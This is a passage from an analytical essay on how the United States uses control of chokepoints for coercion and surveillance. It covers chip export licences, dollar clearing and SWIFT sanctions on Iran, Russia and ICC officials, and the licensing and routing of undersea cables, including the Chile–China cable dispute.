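Refusing chip licences hurts the target more than the United States, but the imbalance is smaller than with rare earths. The United States gives up large sales, and Fishman describes a split in the Trump administration between officials who want to slow China's AI and others who want to keep China buying American chips. A data centre can also keep running on the chips it already has, whereas a bank cut off from SWIFT loses the service at once. Refusing new chips limits how fast a country's compute can grow, which matters most when the newest chips are much better than the old ones.

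### What the models leave out

The formulas describe what happens after firms have had time to adjust but before a country can build a new industry or payment system. They don't cover the first weeks, when the damage is often worst, or the later years, when new suppliers appear. Fishman argues that tightening restrictions step by step gives the target time to adapt between steps. A government should let a rival's dependence grow and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve if it wants to deter an invasion, but cut the rival off early if it wants to weaken it.

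Secrecy matters because the models assume both sides know exactly what the target would lose. Under that assumption, a government never asks for too much, the target always complies and nobody carries out a threat. In practice governments misjudge, and the sanctions we see are often threats that failed. Cases such as Iran and Venezuela therefore understate what networks can achieve, though it is hard to check claims about threats that worked without becoming public. Russia and China also have reasons to hide their payments from the statisticians whose data go into the formula. The formula covers only the chokepoint effect, since watching a network's users causes them no loss that it would record.

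The model's threats are credible because it assumes that each target firm is too small for its exclusion to hurt the coercer, but cutting off a whole country can. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the Trump administration eased sanctions on Russian oil and lifted them on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to bring prices down. Fishman regards this low tolerance for economic pain as America's main weakness in such conflicts.

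American leverage depends heavily on what other countries do. Clayton and colleagues estimate America's power over Russia at 0.8 when it acts alone and 7.9 when its allies join in. Over China the figures are 0.6 and 4.2. The higher figures assume that the euro area, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the others all cut off the target together, although it took American pressure to get the Dutch government to block one machine. Countries outside the group can also weaken the pressure, as China and India did by continuing to buy Russian oil and gas despite sanctions.

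## SWIFT and the dollar: from tracing terrorists to cutting off states

The United States has used the financial network more often than any other hub, and its power there comes from the route ordinary payments take.

### How a dollar payment crosses borders

Suppose a textile company in Nairobi owes a machine maker in Seoul $100,000 under a dollar contract. The company's bank in Nairobi has no account at the machine maker's bank in Seoul, but it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. The New York bank is its correspondent, meaning that it holds money and makes payments for the Nairobi bank. The Seoul bank has its own correspondent in New York.

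The Nairobi bank takes $100,000 from the company's account and sends its correspondent instructions by SWIFT, including the names and account numbers of both companies, the amount and often the reason for the payment. The correspondent deducts the money from the Nairobi bank's account and passes it to the Seoul bank's correspondent. This transfer, called dollar clearing, runs through CHIPS, a private system that large banks own, or Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve operates. The Seoul bank's correspondent adds the money to that bank's account and confirms this by SWIFT, and the Seoul bank pays the machine maker.

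SWIFT carries only the messages between banks. A bank without it can still send instructions by telex or e-mail, but its partners have to check by hand that each one is genuine. SWIFT verifies the sender and uses a standard format that computers can read. The 239 banks that founded it wanted both features, and it carried its first messages in 1977. A bank that loses every correspondent bank in New York is worse off than one that loses SWIFT, because it has no normal way to pay or receive dollars.

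Governments can step in at several points:

| Point in the payment | What a government can see | How a government can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi bank | Kenya's regulators can ask for the customer's records | Kenya can forbid the bank to pay |
| SWIFT | Officials can obtain the message by subpoena or agreement | The EU can forbid SWIFT to serve either bank |
| New York correspondents | US officials can demand the message and the account records | The US can order them to freeze or reject the payment |
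| Seoul bank | South Korea's regulators can ask for the customer's records | South Korea can forbid the bank to accept it, and the US can threaten the bank's access to New York |

The New York banks run software that compares each payment with the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, on which the Office of Foreign Assets Control names the people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. If a name matches, the bank generally has to put the money in an interest-bearing account. The owner keeps title to it but can't use it without the office's permission, according to *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review*. American sanctions can therefore stop a sale between Kenya and South Korea even if the goods never pass through the United States.

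Over 25 years the purposes of these powers widened:

| Year | Measure | Stated purpose | Legal basis | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Subpoenas for SWIFT's records | Trace terrorist money | US emergency powers | The EU made a formal agreement only in 2010 |
| 2012 | Cut-off of Iranian banks from SWIFT | Curb Iran's nuclear programme | EU regulation, alongside US threats | The EU agreed |
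| 2014 | Fine on BNP Paribas | Enforce US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba | US criminal law | France protested |
| 2018 | Second cut-off of Iranian banks | Force Iran into a broader deal | US threat of sanctions on SWIFT | The EU objected |
| 2022 | Cut-off of Russian banks and freeze of reserves | Make the invasion of Ukraine harder to pay for | EU regulations and US emergency powers | The G7 countries agreed |
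| 2025–26 | Sanctions on the International Criminal Court | Stop it from prosecuting Americans and Israelis | US emergency powers | The EU objected |

The American emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the administration can freeze property and ban transactions without first asking a court.

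### Tracing terrorist money

President George W. Bush declared such an emergency over terrorism on 23 September 2001, and the Treasury used it to subpoena SWIFT, which had refused an earlier request for its records. At the time, SWIFT kept a copy of every message at centres in both the Netherlands and Virginia, so a subpoena to the Virginia centre reached even messages between two European banks.

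SWIFT handed over large batches of messages, which the Treasury kept in a separate database. Analysts were supposed to search it only for people they already had some reason to link to terrorism. SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and object.

*The New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006, and Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped copying messages sent within Europe to Virginia, so the Treasury could no longer subpoena them. The Treasury now needed the EU's consent, which it got in 2010 in an agreement that included safeguards on the use of the data.

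On the public record, this programme kept to terrorism more closely than the rest of the story might suggest. But in 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that the National Security Agency was also reading SWIFT traffic by other means.

### Making foreign banks enforce the rules

Congress passed the USA Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Section 311 lets the Treasury name a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and bar it from holding correspondent accounts in the United States. In 2005 the Treasury used this power on Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau with North Korean customers. The action froze about $25 million, a trivial sum for a state, according to *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a study of American economic pressure. But banks across Asia began closing North Korean accounts, although many had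 no legal duty to, because they feared losing access to New York's banks.

Fines strengthened that fear. Between 2009 and 2015, American authorities fined several European and Asian banks billions of dollars for handling payments that broke US sanctions. The largest, $8.9 billion in 2014, went to the French bank BNP Paribas. US prosecutors said it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, most of it for Sudan, and removed their names from payment messages so that banks in New York would not notice. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank for a year from clearing dollars.

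Other banks then turned down legal business too. The United States allowed trade in food and medicine with Iran, for example, but few banks would handle the payments, and Kilcrease describes widespread shortages. After the United States sanctioned Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, she complained in 2020 that she had to keep piles of cash at home because no bank would deal with her. In a Brookings Institution paper, Harrell (2024) infers that even Chinese banks were obeying Washington. Lam still did not change how she governed.

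### Iran, with Europe and then without it

The first campaign against Iran's banks had wide support. The United Nations had sanctioned officials and state-linked bodies behind the nuclear programme in 2006, and in 2010 it drew attention to Iranian banks and energy revenue. A 2010 American law threatened penalties for foreign banks that did significant business with designated Iranian banks. A 2012 law extended the threat to banks dealing with Iran's central bank, which received most of the country's oil money. Countries could avoid the penalties by steadily buying less Iranian oil, and US officials negotiated the reductions separately with China, India, Turkey, Japan and South Korea.

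In March 2012 the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. Customers who still bought Iranian oil had trouble paying for it. South Korea and Japan put the money in escrow accounts, from which Iran could buy only a restricted range of goods (Harrell 2024). Iran's oil exports nearly halved within a few years. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 on a promise of economic recovery, and in 2015 Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016.

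The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, wanting a new one that would also cover Iran's missiles and allied armed groups. The EU still supported the old agreement and updated a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the Treasury threatened SWIFT with sanctions that November, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks despite the EU law. It said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system and did not mention the threat.

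Farrell and Newman had expected the United States and its allies to be able to use SWIFT "so long as they agree", but the second cut-off happened without that agreement. The banks that own SWIFT and supply its directors need accounts in New York, so the United States could threaten them even though European law applied to SWIFT itself. In *The Wrong Way to Punish Iran*, an essay from the month of the cut-off, Farrell and Newman wrote that the earlier measures had made foreign banks "agents of American influence". But the United States could not make the rest of the world stop buying Iranian oil. By the end of 2025 Iran was exporting more than 2 million barrels a day, according to Kilcrease.

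### Russia's reserves

The measures against Russia in 2022 were joint from the start. Fortune (2022) reported that President Joe Biden sent officials to Brussels days before the invasion, and that meetings with the allies often lasted six hours. Besides cutting banks off from SWIFT, the allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

A central bank keeps much of its reserves as foreign bonds and deposits, which it can sell to support its own currency. These assets are recorded by banks and securities depositories in other countries. The allies barred those institutions from carrying out the Russian central bank's instructions, so Russia still owned the assets but couldn't sell them. Governments had generally treated central bank reserves as untouchable since the Second World War, and Russia had built up its own partly to protect itself from sanctions.

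The rouble lost about half its value within days. The central bank raised interest rates to 20 percent, and the government forced exporters to convert their foreign earnings into roubles. The currency soon recovered most of its losses, and the economy grew again in 2023. Russia was still earning foreign currency from oil and gas. Gazprombank, which was exempt from the SWIFT ban, stayed off the SDN list until November 2024.

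From June 2024 the Treasury also claimed wider authority to sanction foreign banks that supported Russia's war effort, according to CNAS (2025).

### Judges, critics and friends

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Neither Israel nor the United States is a member. The court says it can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, but both countries dispute this.

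President Donald Trump signed an order in February 2025 that allowed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. CNAS counts 15 judges and prosecutors sanctioned that year, along with three organisations that had helped with investigations. Eisner and Benincasa (2026), in *How Trump's Treasury is shifting sanctions to punish his critics*, count 11 members of staff. The only earlier cases were two officials whom Trump sanctioned in 2020 under an order that Biden revoked. Almost all banks that operate internationally have close ties to the American financial system (The Express Tribune, 2026), so a sanctioned judge who lives in the Netherlands can have trouble with banks outside the United States.

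The Treasury also used existing sanctions programmes against new targets that year. In July 2025 it sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes under the Global Magnitsky programme, which covers serious human rights abuses, and accused him of arbitrary detentions. De Moraes was the Brazilian judge in charge of the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump supporter. The Treasury added his wife to the list after the court convicted Bolsonaro, and removed both in December. It sanctioned Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, under a drug programme days after he said an American attack on a fisherman was murder. Treasury officials accused Petro of involvement in the drug trade, which he denied.

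The administration also lifted sanctions on Antal Rogán, a Hungarian government minister whom Biden's Treasury had accused of corruption three months earlier. David Pressman, a former American ambassador to Hungary, told Eisner and Benincasa that nothing in Rogán's conduct had changed. This interpretation of the decision comes from former officials, and the Treasury declined to comment. If they are right, the programme is being used for a different purpose under the same wording.

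The measures widened again in August 2026, when the Treasury sanctioned the ICC's president, the Japanese judge Tomoko Akane. Russia was the only other country to have sanctioned her, according to *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026). On 9 October the Treasury sanctioned the court itself. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," and as expecting allies to join in. The EU called the decision "deeply regrettable".

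A licence allows transactions that keep the court running for 180 days, until early April 2027. Its stated aim, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), is to give the court's member countries time to show progress on American concerns. The United States is therefore using access to the dollar to bargain for a concession, and the pressure falls mainly on its allies.

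Courts have slowed this use a little. On 13 May 2026, a federal judge ordered the Treasury to remove Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert who accused Israel of genocide, from its sanctions list. An appeals court suspended the order nine days later, and by 28 May the government had put Albanese back on the list, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*. Three ICC judges filed their own suit in June.

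### What the counts show

The number of parties under American sanctions rose from 912 in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, according to figures from the Treasury's review cited in Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions* (2021). Over that period the Treasury added more than 12,000 listings and removed nearly 3,000. The number of laws and orders authorising sanctions grew from 69 to 176, and about 63 percent of them came from the president rather than Congress.

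Later counts by CNAS cover the people and organisations that the Treasury added to the SDN list each year, leaving out ships and aircraft:

| Year | Added to the SDN list | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 743 | |
| 2022 | 2,275 | 1,698 over Russia |
| 2024 | 3,135 | |
| 2025 | 1,764 | 442 under Biden, 1,322 under Trump |

Most of the jump in 2022 came from the war in Ukraine. Excluding Russia, CNAS counts 577 additions that year, an ordinary number. Additions fell in 2025 partly because the Trump administration was seeking a peace deal and listed only 74 Russians. Its main target was Iran, with 612 additions. The total under sanctions still rose that year, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update*.

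These figures partly support the defence that sanctions were used widely in response to real threats. In the 2021 review, Treasury officials cite more than 1,600 listings of terrorists and their supporters, and the example of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, which cut its fighters' pay in 2019 and publicly asked for donations. They also credit sanctions with protecting tens of billions of dollars of Libyan state money in 2011. Much of the later growth came from responses to an invasion, a nuclear programme and drug cartels, and it would be odd to call every new listing a departure from the original purpose.

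But counting listings is a poor way to find drift, because a single listing can change what other governments expect of the system more than a thousand listings of front companies can. The court's officials and the three organisations made up 18 of the Trump administration's 1,322 additions in 2025, or 1.4 percent.

### What widened the use, and what slowed it

Sanctions are easy for officials to impose because banks and other companies do most of the work. Harrell cites a study that put spending on financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $65 billion a year. The study came from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, and its figure covers money-laundering checks as well as sanctions. The cost of sanctions alone is therefore lower, but little of it appears in the Treasury's budget. Emergency powers also let a president act without a vote in Congress.

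By the 2010s the Treasury had the staff, sanctions lists and bank relationships it needed, and it could point to Iran as a success. Drezner, in *The Washington Post's Big Take on Economic Sanctions*, thinks the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement may have done much to spread enthusiasm for sanctions in both parties. According to the newspaper's investigation, which Drezner quotes, officials tended to find each new measure justified even when they thought there were too many in total. The number of sanctions therefore grew, although hardly anyone argued for a larger total.

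Some Treasury staff tried to restrain the use of sanctions. In the summer of 2021 five of them drafted a plan of about 40 pages to restructure the sanctions system, two people involved told *The Washington Post*. Their superiors removed parts of it, including a proposal for a central coordinator, and the published review was eight pages long. Two people blamed disagreements with the State Department and said that the Treasury's leaders also opposed the changes. The account relies on unnamed sources, but the length of the published review is easy to check.

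Under the Biden administration's published sanctions review, officials should tie each measure to a clear objective, judge whether sanctions are the right tool, weigh the effects on others, coordinate with allies, and make measures reversible where possible. These are sensible tests, but nobody outside the executive branch enforces them. Jesús "Chuy" García, a Democratic congressman, told The Nation that the growth of sanctions deserved "a real investigation, not a nine page memo" (*The Biden Administration's Sanctions Review Is a Joke*).

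In late 2022, White House advisers discussed a stricter limit that would allow US sanctions only when "core international principles that underpin peace and security" were under threat. The invasion of Ukraine would have met that test, unlike a Brazilian court case. The advisers dropped the idea because other matters seemed more urgent. A senior Biden official set out principles for economic pressure in a speech on 16 January 2025, four days before the administration left office.

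Concern about the dollar was a more lasting restraint. The 2021 review acknowledges that adversaries and some allies were already using the dollar less, partly because of sanctions, and quotes Trump's first Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, on the need to consider the long-term effect on the currency. Europe's need for Russian gas also restrained the allies in 2022. Neither concern did much to protect small targets, because sanctioning a judge doesn't disrupt energy supplies or visibly affect the dollar.

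### How well did financial sanctions work?

The standard study of sanctions in general is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, whose 2007 edition covers 204 cases since the First World War. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the sender's demand and on how much sanctions contributed to that result, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By that measure, 34 percent of all cases succeeded, as did about half of the cases with modest demands.

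In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only 5. He thought force had decided 18 of the others. The disagreement is largely over how much credit sanctions deserve when a government also threatens war, and no scoring rule can settle that. The same question arises with Iran, where American officials who negotiated the 2015 agreement told researchers that the threat of military strikes had been essential.

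Financial sanctions hurt the firms they target. Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema, in *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), compared Russian companies sanctioned after 2014 with similar unsanctioned companies. The sanctioned companies lost more than half of their asset value and about a third of their employees relative to the others. The Russian government took on part of the cost by protecting firms it considered strategic, and the sanctions did not make it leave Crimea.

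Kilcrease's study addresses more directly when control of a hub produces results. It covers 20 American cases, from old embargoes to recent tariffs, and scores each on 11 criteria, such as realistic goals, an effective chokepoint, support from allies and the possibility of lifting the pressure. It rates the pressure on Iran a success before the 2015 agreement and a failure after 2018, and the pressure on Russia as mixed. Kilcrease chose the cases to show a range of tools and outcomes, so they can't give a general success rate, and the scores rest on judgement.

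The two Iranian campaigns still make a useful comparison because the target and the hub were the same. In the earlier one, the United States asked for limits on the nuclear programme, had Europe's support and persuaded China to buy less Iranian oil. In the later one, it asked for more and had less help. It had also just left an agreement that Iran was complying with, which gave Iran less reason to expect that concessions would bring lasting relief. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say how much the loss of European support weakened the later campaign, or how much of the earlier success came from SWIFT rather than from the oil and shipping measures of the same years.

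North Korea is the strongest evidence that even a complete cut-off can fail. It built nuclear weapons with almost no access to the world's banks. It smuggles cash, uses small Chinese banks with few foreign ties and steals cryptocurrency, including $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Once a government has lost nearly all its access to the dollar, the United States has little left to threaten it with.

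## Undersea cables and the internet: watching traffic and choosing routes

SWIFT's messages, like almost all data that crosses an ocean, travel through seabed cables. Governments learned how useful it could be to control such cables from Britain's dominance of the telegraph cables of the nineteenth century.

### Britain's cables

Around 1900, British companies owned well over half of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and many lines between other countries passed through London or a British colony. In *Planning Armageddon*, a book that Farrell and Newman draw on, the historian Nicholas Lambert describes how British officials planned to use this near monopoly, along with shipping, finance and insurance, to disrupt Germany's economy if war came. By Lambert's account, ministers started the campaign in August 1914 and cut it back within weeks because it hurt British traders and angered the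 United States. Some naval historians think Lambert overstates how firmly the government had adopted the plan.

On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war on Germany, the cable ship *Alert* cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send many of its messages over cables that other countries controlled. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The telegram went over an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain, where codebreakers copied and read it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

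The historian Heidi Tworek argues that Germany tried to develop wireless in response to Britain's control of the undersea cables. Wireless made Germany harder to cut off, because Britain could not cut a radio signal, but it also made Germany easier to watch, because anyone with a receiver could listen. British codebreakers read much of what Germany sent.

The United States worried about British cables too. In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson sent warships to stop Western Union from landing a cable at Miami that would have connected to a British company's line to Brazil. The next year Congress passed the Cable Landing License Act, under which a company still needs a licence to land an undersea cable from abroad in the United States.

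### Where the traffic runs now

A modern cable holds thin glass fibres that carry pulses of light. At a landing station on shore, terminal equipment converts the light signals for the land network. Much of the traffic then passes through internet exchange points, where separate networks exchange data. Most of these points are in large cities.

The latest map from TeleGeography (2026), a research firm that tracks cables, shows 1,893 landing stations. The firm counts 596 cable systems in service and another 112 that companies have announced. The United States has 96 active cables and 34 more planned. International internet capacity reached 1,835 terabits (trillion bits) per second in 2025 after growing 24 percent a year for four years, according to figures in *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft order from the US Federal Communications Commission. At that rate, capacity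 doubles in a little over three years.

These totals make the network look more spread out than it is, because a short line between two islands counts the same as a cable across the Pacific, and many countries depend on two or three cables. In 2008 two cables off the coast of Egypt broke, which Farrell and Newman blame on a ship's anchor, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia stopped working.

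The concentration of traffic on land is harder to measure. Farrell and Newman repeat an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic goes through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. The headline of the 2016 magazine article they cite gives that figure for all of Loudoun County, which has many other data centres. The county is certainly a hub, but the figure deserves little weight because nobody publishes the traffic counts that would confirm it.

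### What the 2013 disclosures showed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents on how the agency collected data. Much of the collection relied on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. A special court approves the government's general procedures under section 702, usually once a year. Officials can then order an American company to hand over the communications of particular foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each.

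The NSA used these orders at two points in the network. Through its PRISM programme, it obtained data from technology companies that ran e-mail and other online services. In "upstream" collection, telecoms companies such as AT&T copied data from the main long-distance lines, including messages from other companies' customers.

The agency also took data from exchange points and from the landing stations where cables reach the shore. That gave it access to traffic between Google's data centres in different countries, without Google's knowledge. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said of the American advantage, "This is a home game for us." The Snowden documents also revealed that Britain was doing something similar with the cables that land on its shores. Other European governments spied too, but Farrell and Newman say they relied heavily on what the Americans chose to share.

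The law protected Americans more than foreigners, although the NSA could keep Americans' messages it collected while targeting someone abroad. Reforms after 2013 limited some access to Americans' data, and a presidential directive promised allies more restraint. But in 2024 Congress renewed section 702 and required more kinds of companies to help with surveillance.

Technology companies responded by encrypting more of their traffic, including the links between their data centres. Someone who taps a cable can now often see which computers are communicating but not what they send. Ordering the companies that store the data to hand it over has become more useful by comparison, which favours the country where most of those companies are based.

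### Could the United States cut others off?

Farrell and Newman thought the United States lacked the institutions to cut other states off the internet because, in the 1990s, it had chosen to let internet companies largely regulate themselves. It therefore had few ways to make them act against foreign customers. Successive administrations also wanted an open internet, so they largely avoided publicly pressing companies to serve political ends. During the 2009 protests in Iran, an American official asked Twitter to postpone a maintenance shutdown. The request caused controversy, and the government did not publicly repeat it.

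Yet American sanctions already applied to technology companies in 2019. By Farrell and Newman's own account, the government had written exceptions into the sanctions so that the companies could keep serving people in Iran. This suggests that unwillingness, more than inability, kept the United States from ordering a cut-off.

The US government's conduct after Russia invaded Ukraine supports that reading. The allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves, but in April 2022 the Treasury exempted ordinary telephone and internet services from its sanctions. Cogent and Lumen, two American companies that carry long-distance internet traffic, chose to stop serving Russian customers. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's. Russia stayed online because its networks had other connections. Even a government willing to order a cut-off would have needed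 many foreign companies to cooperate.

Individuals are easier to cut off than countries. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected. The Treasury can therefore use online services against a person much as it uses banks, although nobody has shown that it could do the same to a country. The claim that the United States lacked the institutions for this no longer holds for individuals.

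### Choosing who builds and where cables land

The United States has been much more willing to decide which cables companies may build. In 2016 Google and Facebook joined a Hong Kong company to build Pacific Light, a cable of about 13,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Hong Kong. They had laid most of it by June 2020, when a committee of American security agencies known as Team Telecom advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection.

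The committee feared that China could collect Americans' data there. It also objected that the cable would help Hong Kong become the region's dominant communications hub, so that more American traffic would cross Chinese territory. Google and Facebook dropped Hong Kong and kept the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines, and the committee cleared that version in December 2021.

Because Pacific Light landed in California, the FCC could refuse it a licence. SeaMeWe-6, a cable of about 19,000 kilometres from Singapore to France, did not land in the United States, so Washington tried to influence the companies buying it. Reuters reported in 2023 that the Chinese builder HMN Tech, formerly part of Huawei, had offered to lay it for about $500 million, roughly a third less than the first bid from its American rival SubCom. A US agency offered the telecoms companies on the route $3.8 million in training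 grants if they chose SubCom. American diplomats warned that sanctions on HMN Tech could put the project at risk, and in December 2021 the Commerce Department restricted HMN Tech's access to American technology. SubCom won the contract after cutting its bid to about $600 million, and China Telecom and China Mobile pulled out of the project.

Governments can also pay for the cable they prefer. When HMN Tech's predecessor bid on a World Bank project to connect three Pacific island states, the United States raised security concerns, and the tender ended without a contract. Australia, Japan and the United States then financed a replacement cable, and the Japanese company NEC won the contract to build it.

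In August 2025 the FCC turned its case-by-case decisions into general rules. It adopted a presumption against granting licences to companies that a "foreign adversary" owns or controls. The Federal Register's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets out a similar presumption against any cable that would land in an adversary country. The listed adversaries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela's Maduro regime. The rules also place limits on leasing cable capacity to companies that an adversary owns or controls.

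A second order, released on 30 June 2026, goes further. According to *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it requires owners and operators of terminal equipment to hold a licence, and it bans a cable's main equipment if a company under an adversary's control designed, manufactured or assembled it. Applicants that meet ten security standards normally skip Team Telecom's review. One standard is that the cable must not connect directly to another that lands in an adversary country or has an adversary-controlled owner. A company planning a cable between America and a third country therefore has a reason to avoid connecting to Chinese cables in that country, much as secondary sanctions give foreign banks a reason to avoid Iranian customers.

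The security argument for the rules is reasonable, because the United States collected data at landing stations itself and has grounds to expect that China would too. But the rules depend mainly on who owns a cable and where it lands, and the FCC also uses them to pursue a strategic advantage in technology. It wrote in its draft order that they would keep the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in technologies such as AI, and in an earlier statement on the 2025 rules it spoke of securing "AI dominance".

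*Politicizing submarine cables will limit US digital growth* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses Washington of treating purely commercial projects as geopolitical risks. The editorial ignores how easily governments can get data through companies, as the 2013 disclosures showed. In *Small Agency, Big Reach*, Zhou (2026) relays a Chinese institute's view that the FCC is prominent because the White House wants to keep restricting Chinese technology without the Commerce Department measures that nearly wrecked trade talks. That is an outsider's inference, but it is consistent with the administration's bargaining with China over chips.

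### Chile's cable to Hong Kong

The 2026 dispute over a Chilean cable shows that Washington will use visa sanctions to influence a route outside its jurisdiction. China Mobile wants to lay the cable from Hong Kong to the coast near Valparaíso for about $500 million. A former Chilean ambassador to China points out in Boston University's *Heine Discusses U.S. Visa Sanctions Over Chile–China Undersea Cable Proposal* that all of Chile's internet traffic to Asia now passes through the United States first.

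On 20 February the State Department barred Chile's transport and telecommunications minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz, and two other officials from the United States, along with their immediate families. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of undermining security in the region. Chile's foreign minister replied that the cable proposal was at an early stage and the government had not decided on it, according to Mufarech and Gonzalez, in *US Revokes Visas For Chile Officials Over China Cable Plan*. He described the applicants as private companies, although China Mobile is owned by the Chinese state. President Gabriel Boric called the visa ban a surprise, but two of the barred officials later said the government had known since January that it might come, according to T13's *Cable chino* (2026).

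Critics point out that the United States has about 30 cables of its own to Asia, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Chile, meet Donroe*. Former ambassador Jorge Heine thinks Washington used security language to protect American companies' hold on Chile's connections. No public document confirms that motive, though blocking the cable would certainly keep Chilean traffic on routes where American agencies can watch it. With the Pacific Light cable, choosing routes conflicted with watching traffic, because refusing a cable also means giving up the chance to monitor it.

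The pressure has delayed the project without ending it. José Antonio Kast, an ally of President Trump, became Chile's president in March. By June, a cable to Australia backed by Google and a Chilean state company was moving ahead, while the government had not decided on the Chinese one, according to T13's *Cómo avanza el cable submarino de Google con el Estado* (2026). The United States restored Muñoz's visa in August. In September the telecoms minister said the Chinese cable was still under review, months after the American ambassador had declared the project over (Vargas, 2026, *Chinese Undersea Cable to Chile Still Under Review Despite US Objections*). According to T13, three Chilean bodies were examining it, and the telecoms regulator had raised points about cybersecurity and data protection.

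China Mobile reaffirmed its plans in November, around the time of Kast's visit to China (Vicuña, *China Mobile reafirma planes de inversión en Chile*, 2026). Kast left the cable off the priorities for the trip, according to BioBioChile's *El cable submarino chino queda fuera de las prioridades de la gira* (2026). Gilberto Aranda, a University of Chile academic, expects the government to leave the project on hold to avoid upsetting Washington (El Mostrador, *Gilberto Aranda*, 2026).

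### What a different route costs

Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so each extra 1,000 kilometres of cable adds 10 milliseconds to a message and its reply. The shortest path from Valparaíso to Hong Kong is about 18,700 kilometres directly and 20,600 through Los Angeles, which gives round trips of about 187 and 206 milliseconds. Real cables are longer, but a direct one would still not be much faster. A direct cable would give Chile extra capacity, a backup if other cables broke and a route that avoids the United States, but it would also make the traffic easier for China to watch.

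The companies behind SeaMeWe-6 paid about $100 million, or 20 percent, more than HMN Tech had asked. For Pacific Light, the main burden was delay. More than four years passed between the first application and the committee's approval of the reduced route. Google told the FCC in 2020 that it would have to buy capacity elsewhere at much higher prices if it could not use the finished part. These are single cases, and companies rarely publish what the route they gave up would have cost.

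Security is only one reason to change a route. China claims most of the South China Sea and expects companies to ask permission to lay cables there, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Chinese objections had delayed one project. Google and Facebook have backed newer cables that run to Singapore through the Java Sea, which they presented as a way to make the network more resilient. A company might choose the same route to avoid slow permits or to avoid Chinese surveillance, so its motive isn't clear from the route alone.

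Politics has not stopped cable construction. Spending on new cables has averaged more than $2 billion a year over the past nine years, according to Brodsky's *Building Tomorrow's Internet* (2026). TeleGeography's *Forecasting the Next 10 Years of Submarine Cable Investment and Kilometers* projects that the transatlantic, transpacific and intra-Asian routes will each gain more than one cable a year until 2035.

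### Tapping, exclusion and cutting

Discussions of cable security often run together three actions that need different kinds of power:

| Action | What a government needs | Does it depend on being a hub? |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping traffic | Legal power over landing stations, telecoms companies or online services | Mostly |
| Keeping a company or route out | Power over its own shore, or influence over suppliers, lenders and other governments | Partly |
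| Cutting a cable | A ship that can drag an anchor | No |

A state that is not a hub can still tap cables, but only with great effort. In the 1970s, US Navy divers attached a recorder to a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and a submarine had to return regularly to collect the tapes. A hub needs no such operation because the traffic already passes through it. Being a hub also makes exclusion more effective, since refusing a cable a landing licence does more harm when many cables need to reach the country. Washington's visa bans on Chilean officials relied instead on foreigners' wish to visit the United States.

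Almost any state with a coastline or a merchant fleet can cut undersea cables, and deliberate damage looks much like an accident. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts 150 to 200 cable faults a year and attributes most to fishing gear and anchors. To repair a cable, a ship has to find the broken ends and bring them aboard, where technicians fuse each fibre to a new piece of cable by hand.

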